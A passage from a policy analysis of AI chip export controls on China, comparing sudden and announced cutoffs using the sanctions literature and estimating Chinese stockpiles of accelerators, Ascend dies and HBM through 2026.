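Leaders usually care less about a loss in ten years than about one next month. In the roundtable by McAllister and colleagues, Patrick Shea criticised Copeland for not specifying how far ahead states look. Copeland acknowledged that he assumes leaders value the future as much as the present. He defended the assumption as a simplification that makes it easier to isolate the effect of expectations, and said researchers could relax it for particular cases.

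The assumption makes a large difference. With an annual discount factor of 0.9, leaders who expect a loss of 100 in five years treat it as a loss of 59 today. If they think the loss has only an even chance of happening, that falls to about 30. Even an action certain to prevent the loss would be worthwhile only if it caused a smaller loss than that. A war would probably cause a larger one, and the losses would begin immediately.

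There are good reasons to doubt that the loss will come. The coalition may relax its controls, or the target may learn to make its own chips. The International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* notes that if transformative AI takes a decade or more, China may become self-sufficient in chips before it arrives. Discussing Copeland's example, Shea similarly said that a state whose output falls to 85 can reorganise its economy and eventually get back to 100. Copeland replied that this would be little comfort if its competitors had meanwhile reached 120 or 130.

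Discounting protects the coalition less as the date approaches. If the loss is one year away and leaders think it 90% likely, they count it as 81, and they will make much greater sacrifices to avoid it. A coalition with a five-year schedule might therefore see little reaction for the first three or four years and mistake this for acceptance.

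## The case for a sudden cutoff

If a coalition cuts off chips without notice, the target has no time to stockpile them in response and no approaching deadline that pressures it to act first. Its leaders may still feel that time is against them as the coalition pulls ahead.

Most of the evidence on speed comes from economic sanctions, which governments usually impose to change another state's behaviour. That evidence applies only partly to chip denial.

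### Speed in the record of economic sanctions

In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007) studied 174 sanctions episodes, from the Allied blockade of Germany in the First World War to threats against Ecuador in 2000. They scored each episode from 1 to 4 on how far the sanctioning side got what it wanted, and again on how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two scores and counted 9 or more as a success, a standard that about a third of the cases met.

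Hufbauer and colleagues advise governments imposing sanctions to "Slam the Hammer, Don't Turn the Screw". They think full-strength sanctions offer a better chance of avoiding military escalation than the mild first steps political leaders like to take to avoid an immediate confrontation. Time lets the target find other suppliers, make new alliances and rally its public. Meanwhile, firms at home and abroad undercut the sanctions, and voters lose interest. Their closest category to chip denial is "military impairment", which covers sanctions meant to weaken a rival's armed strength.

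| | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Average length, all goals | 4.4 years | 8.4 years |
| Average length, military impairment | 6.2 years | 11.7 years |
| Average cost to target, all goals | 3.3% of GNP | 1.6% of GNP |
| Average cost to target, military impairment | 2.1% of GNP | 0.7% of GNP |

The cost figures leave out the UN sanctions on Iraq, which were far more damaging than any others.

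These averages are weak evidence for acting suddenly. They measure how long sanctions lasted and how much they hurt, not how quickly a government imposed them. A sweeping embargo can last for decades, as the American one against Cuba has. Hufbauer and colleagues also acknowledge that failure makes episodes longer, because governments hate to admit defeat and because a rival power has more time to help the target. Episodes in which a major power helped the target lasted more than 13 years on average, compared with less than six for the rest. Most of the successes in the military cases also involved force or the threat of it, so they are weak evidence of what a trade ban achieves alone.

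Case histories support the advice more directly. Iacoviello (2025), in *International Economic Sanctions*, describes how the League of Nations responded to Italy's 1935 invasion of Ethiopia with gradual sanctions that left out oil. Italy turned to stockpiling and austerity, and the government asked citizens to donate their gold wedding rings. Western sanctions on Russia also grew in steps between 2014 and 2022, which gave Moscow time to rearrange its supply chains and build an "economic fortress". Iacoviello thinks that a phased approach can "vaccinate" a target against later measures and may also suggest weak commitment.

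Both sets of sanctions had flaws besides slowness. The League exempted the commodity that mattered most, and Russia kept importing through China, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. A sudden cutoff may also fail to catch its target unprepared. In Iacoviello's account, Germany pursued self-sufficiency throughout the 1930s because it feared League sanctions that might never come. After four years of chip controls, China has good reason to prepare for a ban that nobody has announced.

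Two analysts at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, drew a similar lesson from Iran in *Five Lessons Learned From Sanctions on Iran for the Ukraine Crisis* (The National Interest, 2022). They argued that sanctions work best when the shock is "large, sudden, and sustained", and that waivers and long wind-down periods give the target time to set up front companies. The "maximum pressure" campaign of President Trump's first term built up gradually. Trump left the nuclear deal in May 2018, took 180 days to restore the old penalties, and took about six more months to press for an end to waivers for Iranian oil sales. By the analysts' count, pressure was at its peak for less than a year and a half. On this account, Iran never faced a sudden shock, so its case can't tell us what one would have achieved.

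### Why trade can rise before a ban

The argument against giving notice has a firmer basis in the way buyers and sellers respond to it. Suppose a chip costs $p$ today, and keeping it until it's needed costs $h$, which includes the value it loses as newer chips appear. If a ban comes first, the buyer will have to pay $b$ for a smuggled chip or put up with a substitute that costs as much. With a probability $\pi$ of a ban, buying now is cheaper if

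$$p + h < (1-\pi)p + \pi b, \quad\text{or}\quad h < \pi(b-p).$$

If the chip costs 100, storage and ageing cost 30 and a smuggled chip costs 250, the buyer should stock up once the chance of a ban, $\pi$, exceeds 20%. Rumours alone might raise it that far. A formal announcement pushes $\pi$ close to 1, so even buyers with high storage costs stock up.

Sellers also have a reason to hurry, because they lose any sale they postpone past the deadline. They can move the target's orders to the front of the queue, empty their warehouses and run their plants for longer. Trade therefore rises before it falls, a pattern called the announcement effect.

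Its size is easy to work out in a simple case. Suppose the target imports $m$ chips a month, and the ban takes effect $g$ months after the announcement. If deliveries in the meantime run at $k$ times the normal rate, the target can set aside $(k-1)mg$ chips. These replace its lost imports for $(k-1)g$ months after the ban, so the shortage begins

$$g + (k-1)g = kg$$

months after the announcement. Six months' notice with doubled deliveries delays the shortage by a full year. A coalition that has to give notice can limit the damage by capping deliveries at the normal rate. Then $k$ is 1, and the delay is only the six months of notice.

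Afesorgbor (2019), in *The impact of economic sanctions on international trade*, tested for this effect by comparing threatened sanctions with imposed ones between 1960 and 2009. The study uses a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries mainly from the size of their economies and the distance between them. A researcher can then compare trade after a threat or a ban with the prediction. Imposed sanctions reduced trade, but threats increased it. Afesorgbor (2016), an earlier version of the paper, suggested that firms on both sides may be stockpiling. That is plausible, but the same pattern could appear if governments mostly threaten countries with which their trade is already growing.

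Climate economists call a similar problem the "green paradox", a term from the economist Hans-Werner Sinn. If owners of oil and coal expect climate policy to keep getting stricter, they have a reason to extract and sell more now, so a policy meant to cut emissions can raise them at first. Chipmakers are less free than oil producers to increase sales quickly, because they must manufacture what they sell. A factory already running at capacity can fill a rush of Chinese orders only by making other customers wait.

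The best evidence against the announcement effect comes from Russia. In *Threat of Sanctions*, Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025) combined Russian customs records with the dates on which nine governments and blocs, including the United States, the European Union, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, restricted exports to Russia. They compared imports that were about to come under sanctions with other imports, month by month, and controlled for shocks that affected a whole country or product. For restrictions imposed after April 2022, imports were already down by an average of 34% before the ban and by 47% after it. They found no sign that Russian buyers stocked up directly from the sanctioning countries.

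Egorov and colleagues suggest that exporters were winding down business they expected to lose. They estimate that the later sanctions reduced Russia's imports by about $36 billion over 2022 and 2023, and that two-thirds of this loss came from products that were threatened with sanctions but not banned. But some Russian buyers did act early by importing through friendly countries. Those imports rose months before the first sanctions on the products involved.

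The two studies may differ because sellers expected different things. Russia had just started a war, its payment links were failing and Western governments were threatening further sanctions without saying exactly what or when, so exporters had little reason to invest in it as a customer. By contrast, a grace period with a fixed end date offers a last legal chance to sell, and Chinese firms were still finding willing suppliers of HBM shortly before the December 2024 limits. A vague threat might therefore cause less hoarding than a published schedule, provided that sellers are already nervous about the customer. Nvidia and the memory makers have mostly wanted to keep selling to China, so the Russian result probably doesn't apply well there.

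### Changing a policy or limiting a capacity

What counts as success depends on whether a government imposes sanctions to make a target change its policy or to limit what the target can do. Jentleson (2000), in *Economic Sanctions and Post-Cold War Conflicts*, distinguishes sanctions that limit a state's military capabilities, which he calls containment, from those meant to stop aggression or influence domestic politics. He notes that a single episode often has several aims and may achieve some better than others.

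The value of a warning depends on the government's aim. When it wants a policy change, a threat is often its best tool because the target can give in before anyone loses trade. Iacoviello reports that the success rate of sanctions rises above 50% when researchers count explicit threats along with imposed sanctions. A surprise ban gives up the chance of an early concession, and it works as pressure only if the target believes that complying will bring relief. Iacoviello sees little expectation that the limits on China's access to chipmaking technology will end, whatever China does.

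If the aim is to limit capacity, the target's consent matters much less, because a ban on accelerators can keep a state from building larger data centres even if its government concedes nothing. Advance warning of such a ban mostly helps the target, which can import extra chips before the deadline.

A temporary pause in frontier AI development, which would halt or restrict work on the most capable models until a set date or condition, needs this kind of limit. The states that pause must be confident that a state outside the agreement can't train much larger models in the meantime, whether or not it ever agrees to join. A change in that state's policy would be welcome, but the pause can't depend on getting one within months. Advance notice would especially weaken such a pause. In the example above, six months' warning and doubled deliveries would let the target keep up its normal use of chips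 for a year after the announcement. If a 12-month pause started at the announcement, it would end just as the shortage began.

Limiting one capacity can make a state rely more on another. According to Brookings, a Washington research institution, American military sanctions made Pakistan more dependent on a nuclear option by cutting off its supply of US weapons and weakening its trust in the United States. A coalition that denies chips would likewise have to consider what the target might turn to instead, such as stealing the coalition's trained models. A sudden cutoff would still carry this risk and would leave the coalition less time to prepare for it.

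### Diplomacy, alarm and weak resolve

A ban without notice rules out negotiation beforehand. Supporters can answer that talks may follow it, since the target's existing accelerators keep working and the coalition can offer to resume deliveries. Hufbauer and colleagues recommend combining harsh sanctions with incentives, and cite Libya, where the prospect of relief helped persuade Muammar Gaddafi to surrender the suspects in the Pan Am bombing and later his weapons programmes. Those concessions took years, however, and a government may find it harder to concede after a public ban than in private talks.

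The target may also mistake a sudden ban for the first step towards war, because governments have gone to war soon after imposing sanctions. The UN embargo on Iraq in 1990 was the kind of sanction that Hufbauer and colleagues favour, imposed quickly and with near-total coverage and almost universal participation. That December, three of them argued in the *Washington Post* that it would work. The American-led coalition went to war the next month, and they now count the embargo as a failure. President George H. W. Bush admitted in his memoirs that the sanctions had been an interim response until military action was ready. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor less than five months after the United States froze its assets in July 1941.

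The Iran analysts warn of the opposite danger, that a determined adversary may take gradual sanctions as proof that Washington won't use force. Both fears are reasonable, because a sudden ban shows resolve but leaves the target to guess how far that resolve goes. The coalition could reduce the alarm by leaving its forces where they are and saying at once what would restart deliveries. These assurances may not help much if the target's leaders already expect an attack.

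A complete ban also leaves the target with less trade to lose in a conflict, as Hsu warned about Taiwan. Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig (2026) found a related effect in a model of trade and war between Russia and Ukraine. Ukraine reduced its economic ties with Russia after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, which left it less exposed to the damage of a war but made full-scale war more likely by lowering the opportunity cost of fighting. Those ties weakened over several years, however, so the warning applies to gradual separation as well as a sudden cutoff.

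A more technical objection is that slow sanctions may fail because the governments imposing them were half-hearted. Suppose there are 100 episodes, 50 with determined governments and 50 with half-hearted ones. Determined governments act fast in 40 of their cases and half-hearted ones in only 10. Whatever their speed, determined governments succeed half the time and half-hearted ones a fifth of the time. Fast sanctions then succeed in 22 of 50 cases and slow ones in 13 of 50, although speed has no effect. Jentleson adds that the data behind Hufbauer and colleagues' scores are limited, often selective and mostly from secondary sources, which makes it even harder to separate the effect of speed from that of resolve.

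This is a serious problem for the claim that speed changes a government's policy. It matters much less for the argument about capacity, which doesn't rely on a correlation across past episodes. If suppliers use six months' notice to ship more chips, the target ends up with a larger stock, however determined the coalition is. A phased schedule written firmly into law might prove the coalition's resolve, but buyers would also know exactly when to stock up.

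### Acting with allies on one day

For a cutoff to be sudden, all supplier countries have to impose it at the same time. If Washington stops memory sales but Seoul needs another three months, Chinese buyers have three months to order from Samsung and SK Hynix. Something similar happened with chipmaking tools after October 2022, when Japanese and Dutch controls took effect months later than the American ones.

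Each government has to draft rules, consult lawyers and often warn its companies, and with each step more people learn of the plan. If five governments each have a 90% chance of keeping it secret, and leaks are independent, the chance that none leaks is $0.9^5$, or about 59%. Even a single government may be too slow. Brookings observes that it is often impossible to collect information about a target's assets and freeze them in time.

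Traders can also often use one government's ban to guess what others will restrict. Egorov and colleagues found that most of the later sanctions on Russia covered products that another country had already restricted. But Hufbauer and colleagues warn that getting everyone to agree before acting can take too long or weaken the measures, and they describe the fast UN action against Iraq as an exception.

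The United States could move first and apply its rules to foreign products made with American technology. The Iran analysts favour such unilateral action, noting that European banks and companies largely obeyed American sanctions after 2018 even though their own governments opposed them. Hufbauer and colleagues are more sceptical. When Washington tried to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline in the early 1980s, it angered American firms and their European subsidiaries by interfering with existing contracts, and Britain and others passed laws to block such rules. Hufbauer and colleagues therefore advise against cancelling signed contracts except in extreme situations. This conflicts with their advice to act fast, because honouring a large backlog of chip orders would let deliveries continue after the ban. The coalition could avoid the conflict by buying the undelivered chips itself, though that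 might be expensive.

Allies can move quickly after a shock. Egorov and colleagues found that 86.6% of the import flows sanctioned in 2022 and 2023 came under sanctions in the first two months after Russia invaded Ukraine, and that trade before the invasion showed no sign that anyone had anticipated the sanctions. Governments planning a chip cutoff in peacetime couldn't count on allies agreeing so readily. They could agree on the rules in advance and leave only the date open, which would shorten the final preparations. But if the plan leaked, Chinese firms would start buying, so the allies would need to cap deliveries before they began drafting the rules.

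## What China stockpiled from 2023 to 2025 and what was left in 2026

Chinese firms had warning of most American chip restrictions between 2023 and 2025, and they stocked up before the rules took effect. The size of their stockpiles is harder to establish because they keep their inventories secret. Most of the published quantities come from SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm that also argues for stricter controls. Other writers often repeat its figures, so their agreement does little to confirm them.

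### Finished accelerators

In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. According to Malay Mail (2023), which carried the story, $1 billion was for about 100,000 A800s due that year and $4 billion was for processors due in 2024. The A800 was an A100 with slower links to neighbouring chips, which Nvidia had released in November 2022 to stay within the first US limits. The buyers feared further restrictions, according to Data Center Dynamics' *China's tech giants order $5bn in Nvidia chips*. The US revised its limits in October 2023 to cover both the A800 and the H800, a similarly reduced version of the H100.

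At $10,000 each, $5 billion would buy 500,000 A800s. The true number was probably lower, because the 2024 orders may have included more expensive chips and because Nvidia needed a licence for anything it hadn't shipped when the new limits took effect. Nvidia also gave a more ordinary explanation for the orders in Yicai Global's *Web Giants Spend Big Each Year, Nvidia Says*, saying that internet firms spend billions on data centres every year and often order many months ahead. The 2023 orders are therefore good evidence that Chinese firms were worried, but they don't reliably show how many chips those firms stored.

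The H20 restriction of April 2025 had a different result. It came without a grace period, so much of the surplus stayed with Nvidia. On 15 April, Nvidia told investors that it would write down about $5.5 billion of H20 stock and purchase commitments (TechPowerUp, 2025). That figure covers chips and parts that Nvidia could no longer deliver, so it doesn't show how many H20s Chinese firms had already received from their orders earlier that year. When Washington promised licences in July, Nvidia still had several hundred thousand H20s to sell, according to the SemiAnalysis report *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025). Those chips were still outside China, so the US government could decide what happened to them.

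### Ascend dies from TSMC

Huawei's own accelerators depended on a reserve of foreign dies. In an earlier SemiAnalysis report, *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) estimated that Huawei had obtained 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, in violation of US export controls. The dies came from about $500 million worth of wafers, the silicon discs on which factories make them. An Ascend 910B uses one die and a 910C uses two, so the reserve was enough for 800,000 of the 910B plus 1.05 million of the 910C.

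The US government, the analysis firm TechInsights and others had acquired several 910Bs and 910Cs by April 2025, and according to SemiAnalysis every one contained dies from TSMC. These chips are physical evidence of where the dies came from, but they don't confirm the total of 2.9 million, for which SemiAnalysis is the only source.

Huawei drew on the reserve while SMIC was struggling to make Ascend dies in volume. Patel and colleagues put Huawei's shipments at 507,000 Ascends in 2024, most of them 910Bs, and projected 805,000 for 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. Those 1.3 million units contain about two million dies. Even if TSMC had made all of them, roughly 900,000 dies would have been left in the reserve, minus those lost to packaging faults.

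In September 2025 SemiAnalysis expected the die bank to run out within nine months, but expected this to matter little because SMIC would have enough capacity by then. SMIC's most advanced production lines could process an estimated 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026, and a small share of that would be enough for more than a million Ascend dies a year. If the forecast was right, the die bank lasted until domestic factories could replace it, which is what supporters of gradual denial hope a reserve will do.

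### Tools bought while allied rules lagged

SMIC could grow partly because Chinese firms had stockpiled chipmaking tools. The December 2024 package exempted equipment makers in Japan and the Netherlands from the new US rule on foreign-made tools, in exchange for controls by their own governments. In *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024), The Asia Group expected those governments to announce measures within weeks. Patel and colleagues found that, over several rounds of controls, matching rules often came six months after the American ones, or never. During the gap, American firms couldn't sell, while Chinese buyers ordered years' worth of equipment from Japanese competitors and paid extra for fast delivery.

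Those sales give the allied firms a reason to resist stricter rules. *High-Bandwidth Memory* (Grunewald and Akula, 2026) reports that Tokyo Electron earns 45% of its revenue in China and that heavy Japanese lobbying helped keep the Chinese memory maker CXMT off the US Entity List, which would have cut it off from most American suppliers. CXMT had expected to be listed and stocked up on tools during 2024. The paper cites an analysis concluding that CXMT probably has enough equipment to make HBM through 2026 or 2027.

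Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, up 27% from 2023, according to SemiAnalysis. It had bought almost nothing in 2022 and was now the world's fourth-largest buyer. Not all of this spending was stockpiling, since a company building new factories has to buy machines anyway. Spending figures don't separate tools in use from tools in storage.

A reserve of chipmaking tools has no simple run-out date, unlike a reserve of chips, because each machine keeps producing for years. The reserve loses capacity as machines wear out and need parts or repairs, which is why Grunewald and Akula want the Netherlands to stop the Dutch manufacturer ASML from servicing its machines in China.

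Chinese firms may now be stockpiling tools that no government has restricted yet. In a 2026 study of Huawei's chip roadmap, the research institute Epoch AI examined sales by Besi, a Dutch maker of machines for joining stacked dies. Chinese customers provided roughly 27% of Besi's revenue in the first half of 2025 and 45% in the final quarter. The increase could reflect stockpiling, but Huawei also plans to stack dies in its future chips and needs such machines anyway.

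### Thirteen million memory stacks

Buying ahead of the controls was most visible in HBM. In August 2024, four months before the controls, Reuters reported that Huawei, Baidu and others had been buying more HBM from Samsung since early that year. The version in the Taipei Times cites three people familiar with the matter, one of whom said that China provided about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of 2024. Samsung was the natural supplier because Micron had stopped selling HBM to China in 2023 and SK Hynix concentrated on newer versions for customers such as Nvidia. The sources found it hard to estimate how much China had stockpiled.

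In April 2025, SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei had stockpiled 13 million stacks. Its September report attributed the same total to China as a whole. According to that report, Samsung had supplied 11.4 million stacks directly, including 7 million in the month between the announcement and enforcement of the December 2024 rule. The remaining 1.6 million came from other suppliers or by other routes.

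Chinese demand was mostly for HBM2E, which was then two generations behind the best. The Bureau of Industry and Security set the limit at 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre of memory and noted that all HBM stacks then in production exceeded it. HBM2E was in production, so sellers needed a licence. SemiAnalysis gave a different account, writing that Washington restricted "anything more advanced than HBM2E", which would have left Chinese firms free to keep buying HBM2E. Stacks below 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimetre can qualify for an exception, but it has many conditions. Among them, the seller must be based in the United States or an allied country, and the finished chip must generally stay below the limits for accelerators, which rules out an Ascend 910C.

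### How firm the figure of 7 million is

Almost every later account of the December surge traces back to SemiAnalysis. Samsung refused to confirm anything about its customers when The Korea Times asked about the total of 13 million stacks (*US regulations on China-bound chips to weigh on Samsung Electronics*, 2025). Grunewald and Akula give the same total, with 6 million stacks before the announcement and 7 million after it. However, they attribute all of them to Samsung, while SemiAnalysis attributes only 11.4 million to it.

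SemiAnalysis is also inconsistent about when Samsung exported the 7 million stacks. It places them in the one-month gap, but a few lines later it writes that Samsung exported as much as possible "in that one quarter". If Samsung shipped 7 million stacks evenly over the last three months of 2024, it shipped only about 2.2 million in the 29 days after the announcement.

The policy lesson depends heavily on which reading is correct. On the one-month reading, China bought more than half of the hoard during the grace period, and Washington could have prevented that by enforcing the rule immediately. On the quarterly reading, China bought only about a sixth during the grace period, and months of public discussion about the coming controls prompted most of the buying. Washington could have prevented that only by keeping its plans secret from an early stage.

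Samsung could hardly have made 7 million extra stacks in a month. Epoch AI assumes that a memory wafer takes five months to become part of a finished accelerator, so most stacks that left in December must have been in production before the announcement. To ship that many, Samsung would have had to draw on inventory or divert stacks from other customers. That is possible, because it had largely failed to win orders from Western accelerator makers and had known for months that the Chinese market might close.

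Korean trade data can't settle the question. Grunewald and Akula value the 7 million stacks at over $1 billion. At 16 gigabytes per stack and the $15 per gigabyte that Epoch AI uses in its estimates, they would be worth about $1.7 billion. South Korea exported $14.5 billion of chips in December 2024, a record month, according to SemiMedia's *South Korea's 2024 chip exports surge 43.9%* (2025). The surge would have been 7% to 12% of that. The claim is therefore possible, but other customers around the world were also buying far more memory than the year before.

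Most of the fall in Korean chip exports to China in early 2025 probably had causes other than the HBM controls. Silicon UK's *South Korea Sees China Chip Exports Slump* reports that these exports were 22.5% lower in January than a year earlier and 31.8% lower in February, and attributes this largely to the controls. But the February fall was worth about $1.9 billion, which is more than the value of the whole alleged surge of 7 million stacks, and China is unlikely to have been buying that much HBM in a single month a year earlier.

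Korean statistics also combine HBM with mobile memory in one category. KED Global found that exports in this category to Taiwan, where TSMC packages HBM into Nvidia's chips, fell 51% between December and January, although no rule restricted them. A similar fall in sales to China could therefore be seasonal.

Samsung's own accounts provide only limited evidence of how much HBM China stockpiled. TechNode's *Samsung and SK Hynix saw strong growth in China in 2024* (2025) reports that Samsung's exports to China rose by 53.9% that year. The increase was worth about $17 billion and included phones and televisions, so it can't confirm the sale of 11.4 million HBM stacks, which would have cost under $3 billion at Epoch AI's price. According to TrendForce (2025), Samsung told investors in January 2025 to expect a temporary gap in HBM demand, partly because of US export controls and partly because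 major customers were waiting for an improved version.

The safest conclusion is that Samsung sold China several million stacks in the last quarter of 2024, probably with a rush in December. The Reuters report makes it very likely that Chinese firms had stocked up heavily by then, because the report appeared before anyone knew what the rule would contain. The figure of 7 million in one month is a single firm's estimate.

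### Where the memory went

At eight stacks each, 13 million stacks would supply about 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs. SemiAnalysis counted 507,000 Ascends in 2024 and projected 805,000 for 2025, many of them 910Bs, which need half as much memory. If all the 2024 units were 910Bs, the two years of production would contain about 7.9 million stacks. That leaves about 5 million unexplained, yet SemiAnalysis expected China to run out of foreign HBM by the end of 2025.

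Two of Epoch AI's assumptions account for nearly all of the difference. It assumes that 80% of the stacks went to Huawei and the rest to other Chinese chip designers. It also assumes a packaging yield of 80%, meaning that one accelerator in five is lost, along with its memory, when Huawei's suppliers join the dies to the memory. Applying both assumptions to SemiAnalysis's production figures gives the following balance.

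| | Millions of stacks |
|---|---|
| Bought in total | 13.0 |
| Went to other firms | −2.6 |
| Used for 507,000 units in 2024, all counted as 910Bs | −2.5 |
| Used for 152,000 910Bs in 2025 | −0.8 |
| Used for 653,000 910Cs in 2025 | −6.5 |
| Left at the end of 2025 | 0.6 |

The remaining 600,000 stacks would make fewer than 60,000 910Cs, so the reserve would have been nearly empty. The headline figure of 1.6 million 910Cs overstated what Huawei could build, because the whole stockpile was enough for only about 1.04 million after the same two deductions.

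Epoch AI itself estimates that more memory was left, enough for 280,000 910Cs at the start of 2026. It subtracts only the memory in chips that Huawei made from late 2024 onwards (about 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs), so it treats the memory in earlier chips as separate from the stockpile. That is reasonable if Huawei had used the earlier memory before it began stockpiling, but SemiAnalysis doesn't make clear whether the 13 million includes it.

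The result also depends heavily on the yield, which Huawei doesn't publish. Grunewald and Akula assume that only 70% of packaged chips work. At that rate, the production in the table would have needed 11.2 million stacks, more than Huawei's entire share, and the memory would have run out before the end of 2025. Estimates of the reserve at the start of 2026 therefore range from nothing to about a third of a year's production. Chinese planners presumably know more than outsiders, but they too would have to collect the figures from several companies.

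### The shortage forecast for 2026

In September 2025, SemiAnalysis expected Huawei's production to fall sharply in 2026. It forecast that CXMT would make only about 2 million HBM stacks that year, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. It thought Huawei could make more than 5 million if memory were unlimited.

Other estimates of domestic HBM were higher. In February 2026 Grunewald and Akula guessed that Chinese manufacturers would make a total of about 7 million stacks that year, enough for 600,000 accelerators. Much of the difference comes from assumptions about timing. SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT was starting 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025 and would be starting 30,000 in 2026. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches the higher rate only at the end of 2026, and that it takes five months to turn a wafer into part of a finished accelerator. Together, these assumptions cut its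 estimate of how many accelerators Huawei will make with domestic HBM in 2026 by three quarters.

Total production doesn't appear to have fallen as SemiAnalysis predicted. Epoch AI's central estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascends, almost twice its 2025 figure of 800,000. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million that year. Both figures are expectations, not counts of deliveries, and they aren't fully independent because Epoch AI's estimate relies partly on Huawei's reported plans.

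| Accelerator | Estimated units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Foreign HBM |

SemiAnalysis's forecast for domestic HBM has held up well, though it was perhaps slightly optimistic. It expected enough for 250,000 to 300,000 accelerators, and Epoch AI estimates 240,000 with less memory in each. SemiAnalysis was wrong about total production because Huawei found other memory. Half of the 2026 units are 950PRs, which probably use a version of the cheaper memory found in phones and laptops. SemiAnalysis had considered that option and rejected it as unsuitable for the leading models. But Huawei designed the 950PR, which has half the memory bandwidth of a 910C, for the stage in which a model reads a user's prompt. That stage needs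 a lot of arithmetic but less memory bandwidth.

Foreign HBM also lasted longer than SemiAnalysis expected. Some has continued to reach China in breach of the controls, though Epoch AI calls estimates of the amount highly speculative. Epoch AI thinks these supplies let Huawei save part of its stockpile during 2025, which raises the number of 910Cs Huawei can make in 2026 from 280,000 to 430,000.

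The number of chips overstates the recovery. Epoch AI converts each chip model into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same rated arithmetic speed. The 1.5 million Ascends equal 880,000 H100s by this measure. A 910C counts as about four-fifths of an H100 and a 950 as half, so the chips with foreign memory make up a third of the units produced but over 40% of their total computing power.

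Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its HBM stockpile during 2026. It estimates that production with Chinese HBM alone could reach about a million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, slightly more than Huawei's total for 2026. If that is right, the stockpile will run out well before domestic HBM can replace it, and Huawei will have to rely on slower memory in the meantime. By contrast, SMIC's capacity to make dies had probably caught up before the die bank was empty.

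### Old parts and the newest chips

Some experts doubt that stockpiling can do much to defeat chip denial. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed an international agreement to withhold advanced chips from states that don't regulate AI development to a common standard. The proposal assumes that "state-of-the-art chips are hard to stockpile", because new generations make older ones out of date within years or even months. Companies that couldn't keep buying would then be unable to compete at the frontier.

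Chinese firms could stockpile only what foreign suppliers would sell them, and after October 2022 that no longer included Nvidia's best chips. They bought A800s, reduced versions of a 2020 chip, and memory two generations behind the best. Huawei's dies came from a manufacturing process that TSMC introduced in 2018. If the entire reserve of 13 million memory stacks had gone into 910Cs, those chips would have provided about as much computing power as Nvidia will ship in two to three weeks of 2026, based on Epoch AI's estimate for Nvidia.

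Parts keep their value better than Belfield's argument suggests, since they remain useful as long as someone makes a chip that needs them. Huawei could keep making the 910C, its best accelerator of 2025, with stockpiled Korean memory and Taiwanese dies after both suppliers had stopped selling to it. But a newer design may not accept the old parts. The 950DT has space for four memory stacks and needs at least 24 gigabytes in each, so it can't use Huawei's 16-gigabyte HBM2E stacks. Epoch AI therefore expects Huawei to put the rest of the stockpile into more 910Cs.

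A stockpile like this can't help a country keep up with the leaders in AI for long, though it remains useful for running existing models. It also made up a large share of China's supply, because Huawei built most of its accelerators in 2024 and 2025 from foreign parts. The coalition could therefore consider the stockpile small, while Chinese officials had good reason to worry about it running out.

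## How fast the loss arrives: a worked calculation

Whether a stockpile spreads a loss or only postpones it depends as much on the growth of domestic output as on the size of the stockpile.

### A larger stock and the same fall

Let $D$ be the number of accelerators a target puts into use each month, $P$ the number its own factories make and $S$ the number in storage. (Some of these letters had other meanings in earlier formulas.) Once a cutoff stops all imports, and if neither $D$ nor $P$ changes, the runway is

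$$\frac{S}{D-P}.$$

In a hypothetical case, the target uses 100 accelerators a month, makes 20 and imports the other 80. If a sudden cutoff comes when it has 300 in storage, they cover the shortfall for 3.75 months. If the coalition instead announces the cutoff in advance, the target stockpiles and has 1,200 when imports stop, enough for 15 months. It could add the extra 900 in a little over 11 months by doubling its imports.

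In both cases, use of new chips then falls overnight from 100 to 20. Hoarding delays this 80% drop by about 11 months but doesn't make it smaller. The target does permanently gain 900 more accelerators in its data centres.

### The growth that avoids a cliff

Now suppose domestic output rises by $g$ accelerators a month, every month. The shortfall starts at $D-P$, shrinks by $g$ a month and disappears after $(D-P)/g$ months. On a graph it forms a triangle, and the area of the triangle is the number of accelerators the target must take from storage:

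$$\frac{1}{2}\,(D-P)\cdot\frac{D-P}{g} = \frac{(D-P)^2}{2g}.$$

The target avoids any fall in use if its stock is at least this large. Rearranged, the condition gives the slowest growth that will do:

$$g = \frac{(D-P)^2}{2S}.$$

With 300 accelerators in storage, monthly output must grow by 10.7 each month to reach 100 within seven and a half months. That is hardly possible unless new factories are almost ready when the cutoff comes. With 1,200 in storage, monthly output can take 30 months to reach 100, so growth of 2.7 each month is enough.

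If growth is slower than this, use falls by

$$\sqrt{(D-P)^2 - 2gS}$$

when the stock runs out.

| Monthly growth in output | Fall in use with a stock of 300 | Fall in use with a stock of 1,200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80, after 3.8 months | 80, after 15 months |
| 1 | 76, after 3.8 months | 63, after 17 months |
| 2 | 72, after 3.9 months | 40, after 20 months |
| 3 | 68, after 4.1 months | None |

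With the small stock, the target's supply falls steeply in about four months, whether its factories do well or badly. With the large stock, the outcome depends almost entirely on growth. A government that expects its monthly output to grow by three accelerators each month can expect the 1,200 in stock to last until it is self-sufficient. A government with the same stock that expects growth of only one a month can expect to run out after 17 months and lose almost two-thirds of its supply.

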